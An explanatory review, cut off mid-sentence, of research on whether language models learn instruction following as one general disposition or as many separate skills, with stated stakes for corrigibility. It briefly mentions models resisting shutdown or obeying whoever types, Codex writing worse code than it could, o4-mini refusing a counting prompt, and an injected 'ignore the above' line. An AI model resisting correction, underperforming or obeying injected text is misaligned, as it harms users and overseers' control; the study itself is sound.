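# Is instruction following a single general disposition or a patchwork of learned tasks?

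## What the question means and how it can be tested

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a request in ordinary language asks. Chatbots and coding agents depend on it. Developers train it with examples that cover only a small fraction of the requests people later make, yet the resulting models also carry out many requests unlike any of the examples. Researchers disagree about why. Training may produce one general tendency to follow instructions, which then applies to any instruction the model can understand. Or it may produce many separate skills, such as summarizing, translating or keeping to a word limit, which together cover enough requests to look like one general ability.

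For AI safety, the answer matters mainly because of corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by those with the authority to order it. "Stop, and let us retrain you" is an instruction, so a model with a general tendency to follow instructions might comply even if its training never included a shutdown request. If the skills are separate, a model could learn to follow thousands of kinds of request about documents and code without learning to accept shutdown or retraining. But a model can follow instructions without being corrigible. It may obey whoever is typing, including a thief, or resist shutdown because it was told to finish a job no matter what. Corrigibility also covers conduct that nobody requests at the time, such as leaving the off switch in working order.

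### From predicting text to following instructions

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. It may have a lot of knowledge, but nothing in its training favors answering a request over continuing it. After the line "summarize this in exactly 20 words", a base model might produce a summary or another similar request, since web pages contain both.

Instruction tuning trains a base model further on instructions paired with good responses. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) defines the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the completion given the instruction, so each training step makes the good response somewhat more probable after that instruction. The objective contains no term for obedience in general, so any generality is a by-product. Many early datasets also relied on templates, which are fixed wordings and layouts with slots for a task's examples.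 Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023), in *Large Language Model Instruction Following*, point out that a template is not necessarily an instruction, since one that only labels the input and the output gives no information about the task. A model could in principle learn to recognize templates without learning to read instructions.

In human-feedback training, people rank alternative responses to the same prompt, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. If the prompt asks for a 20-word summary, the program counts the words and gives a reward only if there are exactly 20. Researchers use the term "constraint" for a requirement on the form or content of a response, such as a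 word limit or a forbidden word. RLVR suits constraints that a program can check, but counting words does not measure the quality of the summary.

### InstructGPT

The question goes back to a side result in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The OpenAI team started from the base model GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses. They tuned the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000, and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 more. The contractors preferred outputs from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

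More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English and very little of it was code, but the model still answered questions about code and followed some instructions in other languages. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 wrote three more writing prompts in French, while InstructGPT began the story. Ouyang and colleagues took these results to suggest that their models could "generalize the notion of 'following instructions.'"

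The InstructGPT paper gave only thin evidence that instruction following carried over to other languages and programming. It did not measure the effect, it used prompts picked to illustrate it, and the model often replied in English to instructions in other languages. GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting, so the training had not taught French or programming. The habit of doing such tasks on request seems to be what carried over. But the same model performed worse on instructions with several constraints at once and on requests for a summary in a set number of sentences, which is hard to explain if it had learned to follow instructions in general.

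### What a failure shows

Suppose a user asks a model to "summarize this in exactly 20 words" and it writes 26. It may have misunderstood the instruction, perhaps by treating "exactly 20" as approximate. It may have understood but been unable to keep count. Or it may have been able to comply but not disposed to, for instance because training had rewarded fuller answers. Only the last explanation is direct evidence against a general disposition to comply. Competence, the ability to do what an instruction asks, is separate from that disposition, so a model with a perfectly general disposition would still fail at tasks it could not do.

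*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, offers an experimental way to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of inclination. It counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, a little fine-tuning or a similar method can get the model to do it without adding new abilities. A model is misaligned with the user if it gives one output where the user would prefer another, and is capable both of producing the preferred output and of telling which one the user wants. The researchers placed code with subtle bugs before a programming problem and found that Codex then wrote worse code than it could otherwise write. Explicitly instructing it to write correct code anyway helped only a little. They inferred that Codex had the ability to write better code but lacked the inclination, although they assumed without testing that it could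 learn to detect the instruction.

Models that miss an exact length seem mostly to lack the ability to count their words. In *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, Xie and Lee (2025) asked models for passages of exact lengths between 1 and 1,000 words. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 hit the target 1.9% of the time. When the prompt made it write a descending number before every word, so that the count was visible in its output, it succeeded 94.2% of the time with no change to its weights. On short news summaries, which are much closer to the 20-word case, the rate rose from 72.3% to 96.4%. The longer prompt also stated the requirement more fully, so some of the gain could reflect better understanding, but a shortage of counting ability explains most of it well. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) independently supports this explanation. It found that the small model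 Llama-3.1-8B estimated the length of its output better in words than in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), and kept to word limits better than to token limits. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini failed differently, sometimes refusing or stopping after the first few numbers. Xie and Lee suspect that the countdown resembled a request to disclose its private reasoning. A program that only counts words would score that refusal the same as a miscount.

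A cleaner test of inclination uses requests that demand almost no extra skill. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave models from the Qwen3.5 family multiple-choice questions and told them to choose an incorrect option. They counted a failure only on questions that the model had answered correctly under the normal instruction:

$$\text{failure rate} = P(\text{still gives the correct answer} \mid \text{answers correctly when asked to})$$

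On a set of middle-school reading questions, the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, answered 70% correctly when asked to. When told not to give the right answer to those same questions, it still did so 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model's failure rate was 4%. Because the measure includes only questions the model had answered correctly, ignorance of the answer can't explain these failures. But the smallest model may not have understood such an unusual instruction, so part of the 96% may reflect failures of understanding.

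It also helps to give partial credit. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) scores whether an answer is of the type the instruction asked for separately from whether it is right. By that standard, summaries of 22 and 200 words that both exceed a short word limit are different failures, since only the shorter one shows an attempt to meet the limit.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In the standard model of a capability, the probability of success on an item is $\sigma(a(\theta - b))$, where $\theta$ is the ability, $b$ the difficulty of the item, $a$ the steepness of the curve and $\sigma$ the S-shaped logistic function. More ability never hurts. For a tendency they multiply two such curves,

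$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta)),$$

with $A$ scaling the peak to 1, so that success is likely only while the tendency $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. Their experiments concerned traits such as risk aversion, but the shape suits compliance as well. If the text for summary happens to contain the sentence "ignore the above and write a poem", a model that is too ready to follow instructions will write the poem. They also kept their test questions easy on purpose, so that ability would not limit the score.

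### The competing views

On the general-disposition view, training produces a single tendency to comply with instructions of any kind. The view is appealing because it explains compliance with instructions involving French, code and everything else by one tendency, and attributes failures to a lack of competence. The tests above matter because a defender of the view could otherwise explain away any failure in this way.

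The patchwork view holds that training produces many separate skills, each tied to a family of instructions. This fits how training works, one instruction and one response at a time, and it explains why a model can be reliable on one sort of request and fail on a similar one. It is harder to reconcile with InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French after fine-tuning mostly on English, unless "write a story" in English and in French count as one family.

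In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) argue for a position in between, that only related instructions share skills. On nine tasks, including word count, topic and tone, they trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from a model's internal activations whether its response had met the instruction. Probes trained on a single task generally did better than one trained on all nine, and only some of them worked on other tasks. But these probes detect success, which depends on both the model's ability to follow an instruction and its inclination to do so, and the largest of the three models tested had only 8 billion parameters.

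The elicitation view concerns where the capacity comes from. It says that the base model can already match responses to instructions and that tuning only brings this out. Researchers know a broader form of it as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which critics have called too vague to test. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, answer by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with access to the weights:

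$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, training data or small changes to the weights. On IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check, the best adaptation of the base model Olmo3-7B reached 68.5%, compared with 26.6% for the same network with random weights. Reaching 68.5% took a program of about 25 million bits (3 megabytes). After all the later training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference.

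These figures partly support the elicitation view. After pretraining on terabytes of text, a small addition was enough for strong performance. But three megabytes is as much plain text as several novels, enough to hold many separate patches, and Olmo3's later training had included training data for IFEval. The figures are also upper limits, since a shorter program may exist. The elicitation view is compatible with both of its rivals, because tuning could bring out either one disposition or many skills.

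The views differ most clearly in their predictions for requests within a model's competence. The row on internal signals includes steering, which changes a model's behavior by adding a chosen vector to its activations.

| Test | General disposition | Skills shared among relatives | Patchwork | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Model attempts any task it understands | Success on relatives of trained tasks | Success falls off with distance from the nearest trained task | Success wherever the base model has the skill, even after little tuning |
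| New wordings | Little change while the meaning is clear | Losses run through whole groups of tasks | Sharp drops outside trained templates | Depends on how familiar the wording is from pretraining |
| New constraints | Model attempts them; misses are near misses | Practice on word limits helps with sentence limits, less with forbidden words | Model ignores constraints that training left out | Obeyed if light prompting gets the base model to obey |
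| Internal signals | One probe works for all tasks; steering along it raises compliance everywhere | Probes and steering carry over within groups | Each task needs its own | Much of the signal already exists in the base model |
| Instructions that meet resistance | Similar firmness across kinds of instruction | Firmness varies by group | Holds only where training included such conflicts | Gives way where habits of text prediction are strong |

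### Why success on new tasks settles little

The obvious test is whether a model can do tasks held out of its training, but passing it is consistent with all the views in the table. Models regularly pass, and adding training tasks has usually helped, but a large enough patchwork would also cover most new tasks. For example, writing a headline is similar to summarizing, so a model that applies its nearest skill will do well without any general tendency to comply.

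Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, built such a patchwork. They froze a 3-billion-parameter base model and trained 296 add-on modules separately, each on one prompt for one dataset. For an unseen dataset, they took 32 of its questions, looked up the most similar training examples, and used the module whose examples came up most often. Over 11 unseen datasets, this method averaged 53.5% accuracy, compared with 51.4% for T0-3B, a model of about the same size that had learned its tasks jointly. The modules shared no training, so any common disposition could only have come from the frozen base model.

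Another result from Jang and colleagues fits the patchwork view poorly. A single module, trained only on questions about everyday situations, averaged 54.6% on the same 11 datasets. They picked it because it scored best of the 296 on those datasets, which inflates its average, but it also beat T0-3B by 1.3 points on 13 further datasets. A module that had learned only its own task should not do so well on others. Either that task taught something broad, or the base model already had much of the ability and needed only a little training to bring it out.

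These tests also left little room for disobedience. The researchers scored the 11 datasets by which of the listed answers the model rated most probable, so the model could not refuse, wander off topic or ignore the requested format. The 20-word summary is a more revealing test, because a model that merely applies its nearest skill will return an ordinary summary of the wrong length. Jang and colleagues ran a similar test when they combined two familiar instructions by asking for a summary in another language. The jointly trained model did poorly, and a merger of separately trained summarizing and translating models beat it by 2.7 points on a measure of overlap with reference answers. That result counts against a general disposition in the joint model, though the problem may again have been that a 3-billion-parameter model lacked the ability.

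## Training on more tasks

Success on new tasks may do little to settle the question, but how performance changes as developers add training tasks could be more informative. If training instills one disposition to comply, a model should need only enough variety to learn it, and further tasks should add little except competence. If training builds a patchwork, each new task should help mainly with similar tasks, so performance should keep improving until training covers every kind of request. Several groups measured this in 2021 and 2022 with increasingly large collections of tasks.

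### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters. They took 62 existing datasets and wrote ten templates by hand for each. Up to three of these reversed the task, for example by asking for a movie review instead of asking whether a review was positive. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by task type.

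"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested its model, FLAN, on each cluster of similar datasets by training a separate version on the other clusters. For natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it also left out the paraphrase datasets because they were too similar. Some earlier work had left out only the test dataset, so a model could train on similar ones. Under the stricter rule, and with the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples.

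To test the effect of adding task clusters, Wei and colleagues held out three (inference, factual questions and commonsense reasoning) and trained on between one and seven of the others. Average performance on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and it had not leveled off at seven. But they added the clusters in order from most tasks to fewest, so the results don't show whether the gains came from the number of clusters or from their size or content.

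"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" also reports results for two versions of FLAN trained without instructions. One saw only inputs and outputs, and the other saw a label such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" before each input. Both did much worse on held-out task clusters than the version trained with instructions, and the second did so even when the test included labels. Training on many tasks therefore doesn't fully explain FLAN's gains, and the written instructions also contributed.

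Instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters but hurt it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that the roughly 40 training tasks filled the small models' capacity, while the large ones had room left to learn how to follow instructions. If so, only the large models learned something more general than a patchwork of tasks.

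T0 makes that account doubtful. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) describe this 11-billion-parameter model, which they trained from a version of Google's T5, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. They found that even a 3-billion-parameter version improved on held-out tasks. They suggest two reasons for the difference from FLAN. T5 was pretrained differently, by filling in missing passages, and their prompts, written by 36 volunteers, were more varied. If either explanation is right, FLAN's result does not mark a size below which models can only learn separate tasks.

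Sanh and colleagues held out four types of task from training: inference, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. Their model, T0, matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with about a sixteenth of the parameters. They also compared versions of T0 trained on 39, 49 and 55 datasets. Median accuracy rose at both steps on all five datasets in the comparison, but the range is too narrow to show where gains might flatten.

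T0's result on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, is hard for the general-disposition view to explain. Its median accuracy was 33.65% with instructions and 57.93% without them. A model that had learned to use instructions in general shouldn't lose 24 points when given them. The elicitation view explains the drop better, because base models learn to continue unfinished passages and the instruction only makes the text less familiar. Sanh and colleagues took no position on why prompts help with new tasks.

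### From dozens of tasks to 1,800

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and usually a few worked examples. The researchers held out 12 types for testing, containing 154 tasks (119 in English), and dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. That left 757 English tasks for training. Models had to write their answers, whereas in T0's main tests they ranked listed options. The researchers scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with reference answers on a scale up to 100.

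Their 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, scored 62.0 on the English test tasks. InstructGPT scored 52.1, and a T5 model trained directly on the test tasks reached 74.3. In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, the score grew log-linearly with the number of training tasks $N$:

$$\text{score} \approx a + b\log_2 N,$$

so every doubling of $N$ added about the same amount, $b$. This continued up to all 757 tasks. Adding examples of the same tasks stopped helping at just 64 per task. In their survey, Lou and colleagues cite other studies that also found the number of tasks to matter, but they note that the gains from extra tasks are unstable, especially in very small models.

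Some of the improvement from training on more tasks looks like greater competence. A smaller T5 model trained on all 757 tasks scored 48.0, almost the same as the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter model reached with 128 tasks. If more tasks can substitute for a bigger base model, higher scores from more tasks are weak evidence that the model is becoming more inclined to comply.

Later in 2022, Hyung Won Chung and colleagues at Google raised the count to 1,836 tasks. These came from 473 datasets in 146 categories, and training on them improved the average result of the 540-billion-parameter model PaLM by 9.4%, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). The Decoder's *Fine-tuning with instructions* reports that performance rose sharply between no tuning and 282 tasks, but differed little between 282 and 1,836. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) also concludes that gains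 become negligible past a certain number of tasks.

This flattening may come partly from counting tasks instead of doublings. Going from one task to 282 takes about 8.1 doublings, and going from 282 to 1,836 takes 2.7 more. On a perfectly log-linear curve, the last 1,554 tasks would therefore add a third as much as the first 282. They were also less varied than one would expect of so many tasks, because most of Chung's tasks came from a single collection, Super-NaturalInstructions.

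In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets of Chung's tasks, from 8 up to the full set. The training data left out MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people. MMLU scores rose log-linearly with the number of training tasks, and only the smallest model peaked before the full set. Scores on tasks in the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, though larger models peaked later and declined less.

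So beyond about 200 tasks, adding more variety improved the models' performance on new tasks but hurt it on the tasks they had trained on. This suggests that variety pushes a model to rely on something its tasks share, since the result is hard to explain if each task only adds its own skill without affecting the others. The shared element could still be fairly narrow, such as skill at answering multiple-choice questions, since MMLU consists of these and FLAN's templates listed the options for classification tasks.

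In a similar experiment, *OPT-IML* (2022) increased the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024. Performance improved on tasks from categories that were held out or only partly covered in training, and stayed the same on tasks that were always in training. Adding whole categories helped when the prompt contained only an instruction, but tended to hurt when it also contained worked examples. The wider range of tasks seems to have improved the use of instructions in particular, since a general gain in ability should have appeared with both kinds of prompt.

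These smooth curves are compatible with either main view. A patchwork would improve gradually as it covered more tasks. But an average over dozens of test tasks would also rise smoothly if the model learned each one suddenly, at a different point.

### When the instructions change style

In the same experiments, T0 scored 32.3 on the Super-NaturalInstructions test, and the untuned T5 model scored 30.2. Copying the answer from a random worked example in the prompt scored 28.5. T0 had done well on its own held-out tasks, but its training added only about two points on instructions that another team had written.

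Wang and colleagues suspect that prompt style caused the poor result. T0 had trained on short prompts without worked examples, while their test used long definitions followed by two examples. They did not test this explanation, and T0 had also trained on far fewer kinds of task, which could explain the result equally well.

Longpre and colleagues provide a partial check by training the same 3-billion-parameter T5 on several collections. When the prompts contained no worked examples, the model trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 35.6% on MMLU and 10.4% on BIG-Bench Hard. The model trained on the original FLAN collection, with only 62 datasets, scored 41.4% and 28.1%. A model trained on an enlarged version of T0's data scored 46.1% and 26.0%. The collection with by far the most tasks did worst on tests in another format, which is evidence that a shortage of tasks doesn't fully explain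 T0's failure. Jang and colleagues also suggest that the kind of training task may matter more than the number.

There is better evidence in an experiment that Wang and colleagues ran with the tasks held constant. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on the same tasks but showed each copy different parts of the instructions, then tested every copy on every format. Three of the copies are enough to show the pattern:

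| What training prompts contained | Score when the test gives a definition | Score when the test gives two examples |
|---|---|---|
| A short task label | 33.3 | 23.0 |
| A definition | 45.0 | 36.4 |
| Two worked examples | 22.4 | 49.3 |

The model trained on worked examples could do new tasks from examples, but when given a written definition of the same tasks it did badly, even worse than the model that had seen only labels. A lack of skill can't explain this, since it did those tasks well when given examples. At this size, then, training did not produce a single tendency to do whatever the prompt asks, and what the models learned depended on the format of the request. One could object that worked examples are not instructions in the ordinary sense, so only the model in the middle row was trained to follow instructions. Models trained on definitions and examples together handled either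 format well.

### Rewriting strings

Base models have already seen summaries, translations and quizzes, so nobody knows how new a "new" task is in a natural-language experiment, and adding more tasks doesn't solve this. Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024) avoided the problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* by training small models from scratch on artificial instructions.

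Each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. The rule "replace ab with ba" turns "cabd" into "cbad". If the pattern appears more than once, the model must replace only the leftmost copy. The model receives the pattern, its replacement and the text to change, and must write the result. It has the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2, with six layers and a vocabulary of little more than the 26 letters.

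The experiments fixed the training budget at a million examples and divided it between $I$ different rules and $S$ texts per rule:

$$I \times S = 10^6.$$

Zhang and colleagues then tested each model on 100,000 examples with rules left out of training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized to new ones, even though they saw each rule more than 3,000 times. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even when they saw each rule only a few times. The change between these limits was abrupt, and the paper gives its location as around 400 rules in one place and around 500 in another.

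In a harder variant, between 10% and 50% of the texts lacked the pattern, and the model had to return those texts unchanged. Models began to generalize at about 400 rules, almost regardless of that share. Models trained on fewer rules copied every text unchanged when given a new rule. They therefore handled correctly every text to which the rule did not apply, and a test made up mostly of such texts would have made them look competent.

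The abrupt change suggests that a general procedure had replaced memorized rules. A model can memorize 200 rules by treating each pattern and replacement as a name for a particular change, but this doesn't help with a rule it has never seen. To handle new rules, it has to find the pattern in the text and copy in the replacement given in the prompt. Similarity between the new rules and the training rules is unlikely to explain the result, because there are so many possible rules. Even if every rule replaced one pair of letters with another pair, there would be $26^4 = 456{,}976$ of them, and 1,000 rules would cover about 0.2%.

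The result also held for a model with ordinary pretraining. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 to replace a word in a sentence with an encoded version of another word. The code shifted each letter along the alphabet by a number given in the instruction. When trained on few rules, the model could handle only sentences that needed no change. It learned to replace and encode new words once the rules were varied enough.

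### What the threshold depends on

The threshold depends on the training data. Zhang and colleagues first varied how evenly the million examples were spread over the rules. With 10,000 rules or more, it made little difference if a few rules took up much of the data. With 1,000 rules, accuracy on new rules fell steeply once the data became very uneven. They attribute the drop to rules with less than 0.1% of the data having almost no effect, which left fewer than 500 that did. This can't be quite right, since the models trained evenly on 10,000 rules saw each one in only 0.01% of the data and generalized well. Perhaps memorizing becomes effective again when a few rules are very common.

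The variety of the texts mattered too. In Zhang, Wang and Charton's longer *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), the pattern appeared a set number of times in each training text and between 1 and 20 times in the test texts. The table gives the share of correct answers on new rules:

| Copies of the pattern in each training text | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
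| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| A mixture from 1 to 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Models trained on 500 rules gave fair results when the texts were mixed, but even 2,000 rules left many errors when the texts were uniform. Varied texts could partly make up for having fewer rules, though models trained on only 200 did poorly with every mixture.

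Zhang and colleagues' experiment on what they call semantic diversity is the most relevant to this report's question. They restricted the rules to strings of a certain shape, such as repeated letters ("aaabbbccc"), repeated patterns ("abcabc") or mirrored patterns ("abccbaabc"). They trained models on strings with many repetitions and tested them on strings with fewer. A model trained on one shape could apply new rules with the same number of repetitions, but its accuracy on rules with fewer was zero. Combining repeated letters with repeated patterns did not help. Models trained on a mix of all three shapes still failed with 500 rules, but with 5,000 they reached high accuracy and generalized even to unrestricted rules.

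A model trained only on repeated letters would have passed the original test, because it handled new rules of the kind it knew. It had learned a procedure for one shape of string, which fits the view that related instructions share skills. But the result from the mixture is encouraging for the general-disposition view. Training on three narrow sets of rules together, none of which included an ordinary string, produced a procedure that worked on ordinary strings. Training on more rules of a single kind did not.

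Even the best of these models could carry out only one kind of instruction, replacing one string with another. No rule involved deleting a string, reversing it or counting its letters, so someone who holds the patchwork view could accept the result as a detailed account of how a single patch forms. The experiment also provides little evidence about whether models are inclined to follow instructions. These models had no earlier habits and no reason to do anything except apply the rule, so they could fail only by not having learned how.

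In *Only-IF* (2024), a later version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues tried somewhat broader instructions. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral to apply a given algebraic identity, such as $a^2 - b^2 = (a+b)(a-b)$, inside a longer expression. With the number of examples fixed at 50,000, training on more identities raised accuracy on new ones. These instructions are still all substitution rules, but they require more interpretation than swapping letters because the model has to recognize which parts of the expression correspond to $a$ and $b$.

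The extension to code generation used real instructions. DeepSeek-Coder, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, was fine-tuned on 20,000 programming requests and averaged 64.2% on four tests that run the programs it writes. Replacing 2,000 of the requests with general ones from the Alpaca dataset raised the average to 67.2%, but replacing 5,000 raised it only to 64.5%. A second model showed a similar peak. A small amount of variety therefore brought a modest gain, with no threshold. The scores also depend on programming skill as well as attention to the request.

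A more relevant comparison in *Only-IF* used IFEval, a benchmark of constraints that code can check. Mistral averaged 25.3% after training on 20,000 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, and 24.7% after training on 80,000. When general requests from the OpenOrca dataset made up half of the 20,000, it scored 43.9%. Quadrupling the number of problems did not improve this kind of instruction following, which is hard to reconcile with a single disposition that any instructed task would strengthen. The gain from OpenOrca is more ambiguous, because its requests were more varied but may also have been closer to those in the test.

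### Later work on task diversity

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms that training on more varied tasks can move a model from memorizing to generalizing. In much of this research, small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have to infer a task from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found this shift in several artificial settings, including drawing balls from urns and fitting straight-line relationships. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that the shift still occurs when the training tasks have a structure of their own, and that it doesn't depend on which tasks the test contains.

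Training tasks need to be varied as well as numerous. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) represents each task as a direction, or a point on a sphere. The researchers trained models on tasks from a cap around one pole and tested them near the opposite pole. Models generalized only once the cap extended to about 120 degrees from its pole, well past the equator, and this angle hardly changed with the number of dimensions. Adding more tasks inside a small cap would only add more of the same kind. For instruction tuning, this implies that a thousand tasks of a few kinds may teach less than a hundred of many kinds.

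Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*, explain how training on a small number of tasks can prepare a model for many more. If every task is a sequence of $T$ operations, each drawn from the same list of $D$, there are $D^T$ possible tasks. They prove that training on roughly $D$ of these, up to logarithmic factors, can in principle be enough for all of them. With 10 operations and 5 steps, a few dozen or so training tasks could be enough for all 100,000. They confirmed the effect in transformers on logic puzzles about odd and even counts, and extended it to arithmetic and translation. A model of this kind would look very general while relying on a short list of shared operations, and it would fail on any instruction that needed an operation missing from the list.

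Reinforcement learning also benefits from task variety. *RLVE* (2025) trained four language models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, which are programs that pose problems and check the answers. Each increase in the number of environments improved results on 50 held-out environments. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 artificial problems from four environments improved a model's mathematics more than training on 25,000 real programming problems. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) reports a similar pattern in robots. These experiments reward correct solutions, so they are better evidence about competence than about a disposition to comply.

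Variety may help by making the model rely on the instruction. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) argues that a model fine-tuned with one fixed prompt can treat that prompt as a constant and ignore it. Training with varied prompts removed most of this problem in the puzzle game Sokoban. Training on 200 rewriting rules could have failed for a similar reason, since a model can memorize the changes until there are too many of them.

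Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, complicate that explanation. They gave three common tasks 90% of the training data and divided the rest among a growing number of rare ones. As the number of rare tasks grew, the models moved from recalling trained tasks to working out new ones from the prompt. But when each rare task kept the same amount of data, the transition disappeared over the range they could test. The shrinking amount of data per task had caused it. The string-rewriting experiments have the same ambiguity, because with a budget of a million examples, every added rule leaves fewer examples for the others. Finding out which matters would require varying the number of rules and the number of examples per rule separately.

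Yan and colleagues also found both ways of working in a single model. Removing the part of the activations that represented the common tasks eliminated at least 84% of the model's gain from the prompt on those tasks, but at most 13% on new ones. Removing a different part eliminated at least 85% of the gain on new tasks and at most 4% on the common ones. If instruction-tuned models are similar, they could combine a patchwork with a general procedure, relying mostly on stored skills for familiar requests and on the general procedure for unfamiliar ones. Yan and colleagues found a similar arrangement in most of the 12 pretrained language models they examined, but they did not intervene on those models, and the tasks were also presented as examples instead of written instructions.

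## Training that never taught instruction following

If the elicitation view is right, a developer should be able to leave instructions out of training, or restrict them to one narrow task, and still get a model that follows many kinds of instructions. Researchers tried both in 2024, after an earlier experiment had shown that ordinary instruction tuning needs little data.

### LIMA's thousand examples

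In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 750 from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and drew the rest from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts were varied, but the responses shared the style of a helpful assistant. *LIMA* introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

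Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and tended to prefer them to those of a LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues also checked 50 responses by hand and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements, but 43 of the 50 prompts resembled a training example in format. On 20 prompts that did not, 16 responses were satisfactory. This is encouraging, but the sample is small.

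A defender of the patchwork view can accept all this, since a thousand varied examples could start off many separate skills. Variety seemed to matter. When Zhou and colleagues tuned a smaller LLaMA on 2,000 examples, those from Stack Exchange gave better results than those from wikiHow, where nearly every prompt is a how-to question. The two sites also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

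### Responses without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, went further by removing the instructions. Given $k$ instructions $u_j$ with responses $y_j$, ordinary instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimize

$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid u_j).$$

Their alternative, response tuning, puts an empty string, written $\varnothing$, where the instruction would be:

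$$-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_\theta(y_j \mid \varnothing).$$

The model is trained only on responses, such as a recipe for tiramisu without the request for it. It can learn what an assistant's responses look like, but it gets no examples of which response goes with which request.

They applied both methods to the base models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B, using LIMA's data. They compared the results using AlpacaEval, in which another language model judges which of two responses to a prompt is better, with a correction for length. Each model's opponent was the same base model after ordinary tuning on LIMA, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Response-tuned Llama-2 won 43.3% of the time, while the untuned base model won 2.4%. For OLMo the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

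Hewitt and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that the model inferred what to do from the words "user" and "assistant", which labeled the turns in the training format. Replacing them with the letters A and B lowered Llama-2's win rate only to 41.8%. The second was that the model still saw instructions in training because some responses began by restating the request. GPT-4 was used to find and rewrite 99 such responses among the 1,030 examples, and OLMo's win rate barely changed.

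### The response-ranking test

If a base model already knows which response belongs to which request, why doesn't it give that response? Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it does rank the right response above other responses, but ranks text that isn't a response at all above both. They tested the first half of this by taking two instructions at random, each with its own response, and checking whether

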